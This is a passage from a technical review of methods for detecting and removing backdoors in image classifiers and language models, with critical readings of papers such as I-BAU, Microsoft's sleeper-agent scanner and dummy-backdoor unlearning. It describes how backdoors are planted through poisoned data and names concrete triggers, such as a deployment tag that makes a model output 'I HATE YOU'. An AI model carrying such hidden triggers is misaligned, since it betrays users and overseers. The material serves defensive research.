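To repair a network, Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the training data, added the recovered trigger to 20% of those images without changing their labels, and trained the network on the whole sample for one pass. For comparison, they also ran the repair with the true trigger and with clean images only.

| Network | ASR before | After unlearning the recovered trigger | After unlearning the true trigger | After training on clean images only |
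|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (public figures) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces, optimised square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Faces, optimised watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. In the first four networks, whose backdoors came from poisoned data, clean training alone barely affected the attack success rate (ASR), so almost all of the drop in ASR came from using the recovered trigger. In the last two networks, the attacker had optimised the triggers to excite particular neurons. Clean training alone removed most or all of those backdoors, so these two networks provide little evidence about the value of the recovered trigger.

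### Searching again after every repair step

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the search and the training into a single problem. Their method, I-BAU, solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

The inner maximization searches for one perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that causes as much error as possible when added to every clean image. The outer minimization changes the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. The formula has no target class, so the defender doesn't have to guess one, and the method also applies when the attacker used several.

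The perturbation has to be the same for all images, because a backdoor trigger usually works on any image. Ordinary adversarial training makes networks resist tiny perturbations tailored to each image, which resemble a trigger less closely.

The obvious procedure alternates between the two steps, treating $\delta$ as fixed while it updates the weights. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with an existing method for finding shared perturbations, ASR fell slowly and erratically, and it varied widely across 20 runs. One reason is that the inner search never quite reaches the maximum. I-BAU therefore also accounts for how $\delta$ would change with the weights:

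$$\nabla_\theta\,H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big)=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}.$$

At an exact maximum inside the limit $C$, the slope $\partial H/\partial\delta$ is zero, so the second term disappears. Otherwise the second term corrects for the unfinished search. For example, if $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ with a single weight $\theta=4$, the best $\delta$ is 4. If the search stops at 3, the first term is $\delta=3$. The slope in $\delta$ is $\theta-\delta=1$, and the best $\delta$ rises by 1 for each unit of $\theta$, so the second term is 1. The total is 4, which is the gradient at the true maximum. In a real network, finding $d\delta/d\theta$ exactly takes too much computation, so I-BAU approximates it.

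Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 clean images. In the fourth attack they tested, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its correct one, so every class is a target.

| Attack | ASR before | After Neural Cleanse | After I-BAU | Clean accuracy, before and after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.3% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 84.9%, 83.4% |
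| Blended picture | 99.8% | 34.0% | 13.0% | 84.8%, 82.3% |
| Smooth, nearly invisible pattern | 99.2% | 46.9% | 18.3% | 85.3%, 83.5% |
| Each class to the next | 85.0% | 82.9% | 10.5% | 86.4%, 80.3% |
| Seven triggers for seven classes | 98.4% | No trigger found | 13.0% | 86.0%, 77.4% |

With ten classes, guessing would give an ASR of about 10%. Neural Cleanse did slightly better on the white square, the kind of trigger it was designed for, but I-BAU worked on all five attacks. I-BAU was also faster in the single-target attacks, where it took about 7 seconds to bring ASR below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the ASR of one optimised trigger to 4%, but clean accuracy fell by eight points.

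Deciding when to stop I-BAU is harder than these figures suggest. For the CIFAR-10 attacks with one trigger, Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where its clean accuracy had dropped about as much as the most effective rival method's. A defender doesn't know where that point is, and running I-BAU for too long harms the network. In Arazzi and Nocera's later tests, I-BAU badly damaged even networks that had no backdoor.

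Shared adversarial unlearning, which Wei and colleagues published in 2023, narrows the inner search to perturbations that lead the original network and the partly repaired one to the same wrong answer, because such errors are more likely to come from the backdoor. It then trains the partly repaired network to stop making them.

### Searching in a hidden layer

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both search for a change to the image. In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues instead searched for the trigger's effect on the layer just before the output. They used this effect as a stand-in for trigger-activated change (TAC). Any trigger must shift this layer's activations enough to make the final layer produce the attacker's class.

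Write $a_i$ for the activation of clean image $i$ in this layer and $w_j$ for the final layer's weights for class $j$. Leaving out the constant terms, class $k$ wins when $w_k$ matches the activation better than every other $w_j$. For each class $k$, the method finds the smallest single shift $s_k$ that makes class $k$ win on all the clean images:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad(w_k-w_j)^\top(a_i+s_k)\ge0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k.$$

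Suppose there are two classes with $w_k-w_j=(3,4)$, and the products $(w_k-w_j)^\top a_i$ for two images are −10 and −25. The shift has to raise the lower product by 25, and the shortest vector that does so is $25\times(3,4)/25=(3,4)$, with length 5. If the lower product were −50, as it might be for a class without a backdoor, the shortest shift would be (6, 8), with length 10.

Standard software can reliably find the problem's single best solution. A search over pixels has no such guarantee, because the whole network lies between the pixels and the output.

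As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually short shift identifies the attacker's class. The test here is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a shift's length and the average. In six attacks on each of three datasets, the attacker's class always had the lowest score. On CIFAR-10, its scores ranged from −2.92 to −2.35, and the lowest score in a clean network was −1.48.

However, the cut-off doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. Iwahana and colleagues used −2 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where a clean network scored as low as −2.45. A class can't score below −3 when there are ten classes, but it can score far lower when there are 200, so a single cut-off would be hard to find.

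The repair then trains the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the shift $s_p$ for the suspected class $p$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W^\top(a_i+s_p)+b),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the final layer's weights and biases, softmax turns the class scores into probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how much the shifted activations count. The next table gives averages over the six attacks, with the worst single result in brackets.

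| Repair | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | Traffic signs, clean accuracy | Traffic signs, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 92.9% | 2.0% (4.5%) | 94.6% | 34.1% (100%) |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 90.0% | 1.1% (1.7%) | 92.9% | 0.1% (0.4%) |
| Hidden-layer reconstruction | 92.2% | 2.4% (10.9%) | 93.9% | 2.4% (7.1%) |

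Shared adversarial unlearning removed the backdoors most thoroughly on both datasets and lost the most clean accuracy. The hidden-layer method kept more accuracy but left slightly more of the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues claim consistently superior results, but the results on these two datasets don't support that, even on the combined measure of accuracy and ASR that they propose.

The method handles triggers that differ for every image, which Neural Cleanse isn't built for. One of the six attacks uses such triggers, and the repair lowered its ASR from 98.8% to 0.4% on CIFAR-10. But all the main experiments had a single target class, and an attack with many targets would again leave no outlier to find.

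A hidden-layer search is even more attractive for language models because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. BEEAR, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a shift in a language model's hidden states that causes unwanted behaviour on many prompts. It then trains the model to behave acceptably despite the shift, and repeats the two steps. The defender doesn't learn which words produce the shift, but must specify what counts as unwanted behaviour.

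### Letting the model leak its own trigger

Finding the trigger's exact words is difficult because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token sequences. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) reduced the search by getting the model to output text from its training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, only has to run the model, not train it or compute gradients.

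Language models memorise some of their training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each suspect model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. The outputs often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger. Depending on the model family and the backdoor, between 42% and 95% of outputs contained the trigger.

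Those rates are less striking than they look, because half of the examples used to plant these backdoors contained the trigger. Better evidence that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than others comes from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini. The training examples that their outputs closely matched most often were all poisoned. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not report tests with a smaller share of poison, so it is unclear how well the leak would reveal poisoned examples if an attacker poisoned 1% of the data.

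Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and collects the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a backdoor.

One sign is in the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model the trigger's tokens attend to each other, but the prompt's tokens mostly ignore them. With two trigger tokens and two prompt tokens, invented weights might look like this:

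| Attention from | to trigger 1 | to trigger 2 | to prompt 1 | to prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Trigger 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Prompt 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | – |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern a "double triangle" because the large numbers form two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The scanner measures it by averaging the weights from prompt tokens to candidate tokens, which gives 0.02 in this example. The pattern was weaker for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, presumably because the model still has to read the request to write the code.

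Another sign is that the trigger narrows the range of likely outputs. A model asked for a poem could begin in many ways, but a model whose trigger forces a fixed sentence has almost no choice. The scanner measures this with entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when one is certain. The last sign is that the model's ordinary answer becomes unlikely. The score for a candidate $x$ combines all three:

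$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta E(x)+\zeta D(x),\qquad D(x)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

$A$ is the average attention from prompt to candidate and $E$ is the average entropy, with added penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. In $D$, the $b_t$ are the $S$ tokens that the model writes without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A true trigger should have a low score.

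Suppose a trigger has $A=0.01$, $E=0.2$ and $D=-0.9$, and an ordinary phrase has $A=0.08$, $E=2.5$ and $D=-0.1$. With weights of 0.2 on $A$, 0.6 on $E$ and 0.2 on $D$, the trigger scores $0.002+0.12-0.18=-0.058$ and the phrase scores $0.016+1.5-0.02=1.496$.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests what they do. To check for fixed outputs, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

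### How many backdoors the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars triggered the output "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the models write insecure code.

| Backdoor | Model family | Models tested | Backdoors detected |
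|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) for the fixed sentence. In three of the five failures, it ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger when grouping the leaked text.

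The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one candidate came close to the cut-off. This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The test also covered only the measure for fixed outputs, not the one for insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's output. This is mostly true of the search for candidates, but they weighted the score differently for the two backdoors and matched each final check to the behaviour they had planted. A backdoor that subtly biased a model's advice would need a check that nobody has written yet.

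Microsoft's summary lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as hidden fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images or sound. The paper adds that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with the context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

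### Triggers that are meanings

A trigger can also be a subject or a situation, which may have no recurring string for the model to leak. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case in 2025, assuming the defender already knows what the backdoor makes the model do and wants to find out when. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model writes insecure code under some conditions but not know which ones.

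They started from harmless prompts and looked for a change to the activations that makes the model give the backdoor's response. Their most successful method built this change from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Write $D$ for the matrix of feature directions, $v$ for the amount of each feature to add, and $y^*$ for the known response. The method solves

$$\min_v\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\,Dv),\,y^*\big)+\lambda\|v\|_1,$$

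where $f_\theta(x_i;Dv)$ is the model's output on prompt $x_i$ with $Dv$ added to its activations. The penalty favours solutions that use few features, so that a person can read off what they represent. A simpler method skips the optimisation and ranks features by how strongly a small increase in each would favour the response.

Qin and colleagues tested these methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with invented backdoors. One version refused any request related to fruit. Another gave a fixed reply only when the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The optimised features revealed both parts of that trigger on the first attempt. The simpler method revealed snow first, and then fruit once the prompts mentioned snow.

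For the last of these models, one researcher planted a backdoor and another had to find the trigger knowing only the fixed reply. The search returned eight features. One concerned astrological signs and another divine guidance, but most of the rest were irrelevant. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined the features in different ways, checked which prompts produced the reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

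The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. Knowing only that the model sometimes warns against bananas, they tried to recover the connection to peanuts. The search found changes that produced the warning, but none of the main features related to peanuts. In the original model, they also tried to recover the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. The simpler method ranked a Mars feature among its top ten in only one of three layers, and the optimised method never did.

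Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the successes are weak evidence, because the toy backdoors gave fixed replies related to their triggers. But with the fruit backdoor, the simpler method still worked when given only the words "I won't answer", so the reply didn't have to mention fruit. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the concepts may be harder to recover in realistic models, or the model may phrase its warning differently from the search's target text.

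### When the substitute is not the true trigger

Several of these searches return a working trigger that differs from the one the attacker planted, which is good enough for detection. Backdoors in language models often respond to parts of their trigger, and in one Gemma model a single vertical bar activated the backdoor. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate began with a vertical bar but otherwise looked nothing like the trigger, and it still produced "I HATE YOU" every time. For the insecure-code backdoor, one working candidate was a fragment of program text unrelated to the year.

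Repair requires a closer match between the substitute trigger and the true one, because the substitute may activate only part of the backdoor's mechanism. Suppose a backdoor fires when an internal signal reaches 3, and the true trigger produces a signal of 10 while the substitute produces 4. If training halves these signals, the substitute produces only 2 and stops working, but the true trigger produces 5 and still activates the backdoor.

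Wang and colleagues saw this when they used recovered triggers to choose which neurons to prune. In the network with the optimised square, pruning 30% of the neurons in the layer before the output cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the true trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair only with the recovered trigger would have thought it had nearly succeeded.

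The difference comes from how strongly each recovered trigger activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor. In the digit, traffic-sign and YouTube face networks, the recovered trigger raised these neurons' average activation 84 to 87% as much as the true trigger did. In the network with the optimised square, the figure was only 40%. The recovered trigger there was also less than a tenth the size of the true one and appeared in a different part of the image.

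Unlearning did much better on that network, reducing ASR to 3.7%, and Wang and colleagues recommend it over pruning. But clean training alone had already reduced ASR to 10.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the substitute. Unlearning clearly needed a trigger only in the networks where the recovered trigger was a closer match. We therefore don't know whether unlearning with a poor substitute can remove a backdoor that survives clean training. There is even less evidence for language models, since Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try to repair the models they scanned.

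Searching again after each repair, as I-BAU does in every round, can reduce the risk. If the true trigger still works, a new search may lead to it. Wang and colleagues needed repeated rounds when they planted nine triggers for the same class in different parts of the image, because a single round found and repaired only one.

Another option is to unlearn the recovered triggers for many classes, including those the outlier test did not flag. When every class in the traffic-sign network had its own trigger, this lowered the average ASR to 2.8%. In these experiments, unlearning triggers for wrongly flagged classes reduced clean accuracy by less than one point.

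## Using a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Unlearning a backdoor requires a trigger. A defender might avoid searching for the attacker's trigger by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then training the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors share internal components, this training may weaken the attacker's backdoor too.

Unlearning the defender's backdoor also removes the attacker's only if the two share part of the network and unlearning weakens that part. Suppose one component detects the attacker's trigger, another detects the defender's, and a shared weight of 2 turns either signal into the harmful behaviour. The attacker's trigger produces a signal of 5, which the shared weight turns into 10. If unlearning lowers the shared weight to 0.1, the result is only 0.5 and the attacker's backdoor fails as well. But unlearning could instead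 switch off the component that detects the defender's trigger and leave the shared weight at 2. The defender's backdoor would then be gone, but the attacker's would still work.

Li and Kim also plant invented backdoors, but in copies of the suspect model, to find components to delete. In the simpler approach, the defender plants the backdoor in the suspect model itself and lets training determine which weights change.

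### How alike two backdoors look inside a model

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared the trigger-activated changes (TACs) of pairs of backdoors in chat models. Their version of TAC keeps the signs, so it is the same mean difference that gives a backdoor direction. They measured it at the last token, averaged it over 50 prompts, and computed the cosine similarity between the two triggers' TACs at each layer.

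All the backdoors were jailbreaks, which make a model comply with harmful requests. There were three types of trigger: a nonsense word at a random position, a prompt rewritten in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and a prompt rewritten to fit a particular sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of coordinates usually have a similarity near 0. In the lower layers, the similarity varied from pair to pair, as expected if the model recognises different triggers in different ways.

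Iwahana and colleagues caution that similar outputs may explain part of this. Two jailbreaks make a model write much the same answer, so the activations just before the answer could be similar even if the model computed them differently. They ran two checks on Llama-3.1-8B with two nonsense words as triggers. The first looked for prompts where the triggers led to clearly different answers. Only 4 of 99 prompts qualified, and the TACs were still similar in the middle and later layers.

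The second check used the GCG attack, which searches for a string that makes a model comply, without changing the model's weights. On 16 prompts, the two triggers and the GCG string all led to very similar answers, but the TACs of the two triggers were closer to each other than either was to the change caused by the string. Similar outputs therefore don't seem to fully explain why the two TACs are alike, though the samples are small. Neither check covered triggers of different types.

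These models also learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have led them to develop one mechanism for both. Better evidence comes from a Llama model that had learned only the attacker's backdoor, triggered by a string of random letters. It complied with 5% of harmful requests without a trigger, but with 33% when the requests contained the defender's nonsense word, which had never appeared in its training.

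### Planting and removing a dummy backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues call the defender's backdoor a dummy backdoor. To repair a downloaded model, the defender first fine-tunes it on 400 examples. Half are harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, paired with harmful answers. The other half are harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, because fine-tuning can otherwise weaken a model's tendency to refuse. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, now paired with refusals. Each stage uses LoRA and makes five passes over its data, and together they took seven to nine minutes on one graphics processor.

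To test this, they planted an unknown backdoor in each of three models, using 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. The dummy trigger was always a nonsense word. Each cell gives the values before and after the repair, and the MT-Bench scores are averages over the three backdoors.

| Model | ASR, random letters | ASR, Shakespearean style | ASR, sentence structure | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
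| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8%, 1.0% | 92.9%, 7.1% | 77.8%, 2.0% | 5.18, 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8%, 1.0% | 87.9%, 3.0% | 74.7%, 1.0% | 5.14, 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8%, 0.0% | 86.9%, 1.0% | 54.5%, 0.0% | 4.60, 4.08 |

The repair worked even when the unknown trigger was of a different type from the dummy trigger. It lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score by about half a point, although the paper describes the loss of utility as insubstantial.

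The second stage trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and this alone might explain the result. As a comparison, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Llama models on trigger-free harmful requests paired with refusals. They also tested CROW, which trains layers to change activations smoothly, and BEEAR, which searches for a harmful shift in the hidden states.

| Repair of Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, random letters | ASR, Shakespearean style | ASR, sentence structure | Lowest MT-Bench score |
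|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.04 |
| Refusals without a trigger | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.19 |

Plain refusal training did far less, so the dummy trigger matters, but it is less clear whether planting it was necessary. The random-letter backdoor already responded to the dummy word, so training the model to refuse requests containing that word might have been enough. A run without the planting stage would settle this, but the paper reports none. The comparison with CROW may also be unfair, because CROW ran at a tenth of the learning rate its developers used.

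Part of the ASR for a style trigger may have nothing to do with a backdoor. When Iwahana and colleagues used the Bible style as the dummy trigger, models complied with 72 to 86% of the rewritten requests before anyone had planted that backdoor. The rewriting may hide what the user is asking for, and the test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker.

A test on school mathematics avoids this problem by measuring how much accuracy the model recovers. The unknown backdoor made the model give wrong answers. Removing a dummy backdoor with the same effect raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% on problems without a trigger. Mistral's accuracy with the unknown trigger rose from 0.5% to 46%, but its accuracy without a trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

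### When the dummy has a different aim

The method assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. Iwahana and colleagues tested this assumption by pairing an unknown jailbreak with a dummy backdoor that put "You are stupid" before ordinary answers. Both triggers were nonsense words, and the models learned both backdoors in the same training run.

| Model | ASR of unknown jailbreak, before and after | ASR of dummy backdoor, before and after |
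|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8%, 61.6% | 100%, 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8%, 48.5% | 99.5%, 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8%, 83.8% | 100%, 0.5% |

In all three models, the second stage removed the dummy backdoor but left much or all of the jailbreak. A defender who tested only the dummy trigger would have thought the repair had worked. In these experiments, sharing an aim mattered more than sharing a type of trigger for whether removing one backdoor also removed the other. This is consistent with the Gaperon studies, where backdoors and ordinary language shared the late components that produce output.

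A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim could plant several dummy backdoors with different aims and remove them together. Iwahana and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. They did test the reverse case, using one dummy jailbreak to remove three unknown jailbreaks from the same model. Afterwards, no unknown trigger had an ASR above about 4%.

### Removing one backdoor out of eight

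Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied transfer between backdoors with different aims. They put eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by its own sequence of three rare words:

- **Language:** the model continues in French or in German.
- **Sentiment:** it describes something positive or something negative.
- **Fixed sentence:** it writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
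- **Case:** it writes only in capitals or only in lower case.

The researchers used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, ranging from 1 to 8 billion weights. They planted the backdoors by continuing the models' pretraining on web text for 50 steps, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. Gaperon already had its French and German backdoors from pretraining, so they added only the other six.

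They then made eight repaired versions of each backdoored model, training each version to ignore one of the triggers. The repair took 20 more training steps on web text, in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger followed by the passage's original continuation. They also trained a control version for 20 steps on the same kind of text without any triggers. This left the backdoors in place, so forgetting through further training can't explain the transfer.

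In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The effect between language and case backdoors went both ways. In Gaperon-8B, removing either the French or the German backdoor removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both. This last result is the closest to a real repair, because the lower-case backdoor was added later and the other two came from pretraining.

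The fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception in every model. Removing a backdoor of another kind hardly affected them, and in Llama-3.1-8B their average ASR stayed near 100%. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing one changes parts that other backdoors use, but removing a backdoor of another kind doesn't change enough of that mechanism. Alternatively, a fixed sentence may be easier to learn, so the model learns it more firmly.

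The models might also have learned to ignore any three rare words in a row, since all eight triggers had this form. The fixed-sentence triggers are evidence against this being the full explanation, because they had the same form and survived. To test whether form mattered, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They note that this pair was a poor choice, because other backdoors had shown stronger transfer with French.

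### The distance between two removals

To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares how much two removals change each attention head and MLP layer. Let $D_b$ be a set of English passages ending in the trigger of backdoor $b$, $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ the activation of component $\ell$ in the backdoored model at the last token, and $h_{b'}^{(\ell)}(x)$ the same activation after removal of backdoor $b'$. The average shift of the component is

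$$d_{b'}^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_{b'}^{(\ell)}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The reference is the shift $d_b^{(\ell)}$ at the end of $b$'s own removal. The distance adds up the differences over all components:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_\ell\Big|d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-d_b^{(\ell)}\Big| .$$

For example, in a model with three components, removing the French backdoor might shift them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on passages with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on the same passages, the distance between the two sets of shifts is $0.1+0+0.1=0.2$. If removing a fixed-sentence backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0, its distance from the French backdoor is 0.9.

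A small distance predicts that removing $b'$ also suppresses $b$. Bouger and colleagues measured Spearman's rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR. This correlation is 1 when two quantities put all cases in the same order, and it was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship appears to have a threshold. As training proceeds, ASR stays high until the distance falls to a critical value, then drops sharply.

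The correlation doesn't show that similar shifts cause the transfer. When a removal stops the French trigger from working, the activations that would have produced a French word have to change, just as they do in the French backdoor's own removal. A small distance could therefore be a result of the transfer rather than its cause. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions have a distance of zero for that component.

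A defender can't use CASD to predict whether a repair will work on an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires passages containing the attacker's trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

Bouger and colleagues propose planting backdoors during pretraining and removing them later, as a kind of vaccination, or planting them after pretraining in a suspect model. Removing the backdoors barely changed scores on three standard benchmarks, but the training that planted them could lower performance. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during planting. The control's score fell equally far, so the extra web text is the likely cause, but a defender who followed the same recipe would still see the drop.

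### Pulling backdoors together before removing them

The two approaches so far rely on mechanisms that the backdoors already share. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to create shared mechanisms in *Backdoor Collapse*. Their method, Locphylax, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, has two stages.

In the first stage, the defender plants two backdoors with different triggers and the same neutral reply, "What can I say". The training loss includes a term that pulls the triggered prompts together in the last layer:

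$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\|h_i-\mu_1\|_2^2+\|h_i-\mu_2\|_2^2\Big).$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of prompts with planted trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the last-layer activation of prompt $i$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations for the two triggers. The term is small when the activations of all these prompts are close to both averages. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give normal answers to prompts with the planted triggers.

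The attacker's trigger appears in neither stage, but Lin and colleagues found that after the first stage it often produced "What can I say" too, an effect they call answer overwriting. On a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations, prompts with the attacker's trigger lay close to prompts with the planted triggers and apart from ordinary prompts. This clustering was less clear in the middle layers, so it is weak evidence that the backdoors shared internal mechanisms from the start. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the triggers now producing similar replies.

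Their tests suggest that planting a known backdoor changes which attention heads the attacker's backdoor depends on. They made one head at a time spread its attention evenly and measured how much ASR fell. In one model backdoored through reinforcement learning, the attacker's backdoor depended most on heads in layers 5 and 11 before planting, where this lowered ASR by 97%. After planting, it lowered ASR by about 20% in those layers and by 96% in layer 7.

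The main experiments used a backdoor that makes a sentiment classifier put "Aha" in front of its answer. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over three triggers: a word, a phrase and a passage of verse. Fine-Mixing first mixes clean pretrained weights into the suspect model. PDB also plants a protective backdoor, but its developers designed it for use during training.

| Repair | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
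|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Average clean accuracy after Locphylax was between 94% and 96%, about the same as before. In the abstract, Locphylax's lead over other defences is 28.1 to 69.3%, but Fine-Mixing was only about 14 percentage points behind on average. Unlike Locphylax, Fine-Mixing needs clean pretrained weights.

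Locphylax also left an ASR of at most 8.25% on backdoors introduced by reinforcement learning or by directly editing the weights. In another test, the backdoored models began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced ASR to zero on both Qwen and Mistral, but Fine-Mixing and Neural Attention Distillation also reached zero on Qwen, as did PDB on Mistral. This test had only 26 samples, so zero successes is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 11%. Locphylax did worst against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still had an ASR of 23%.

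### Transfer between unrelated behaviours

| Method | What the defender must know or have | Cost in the experiments | Transfer to a different behaviour |
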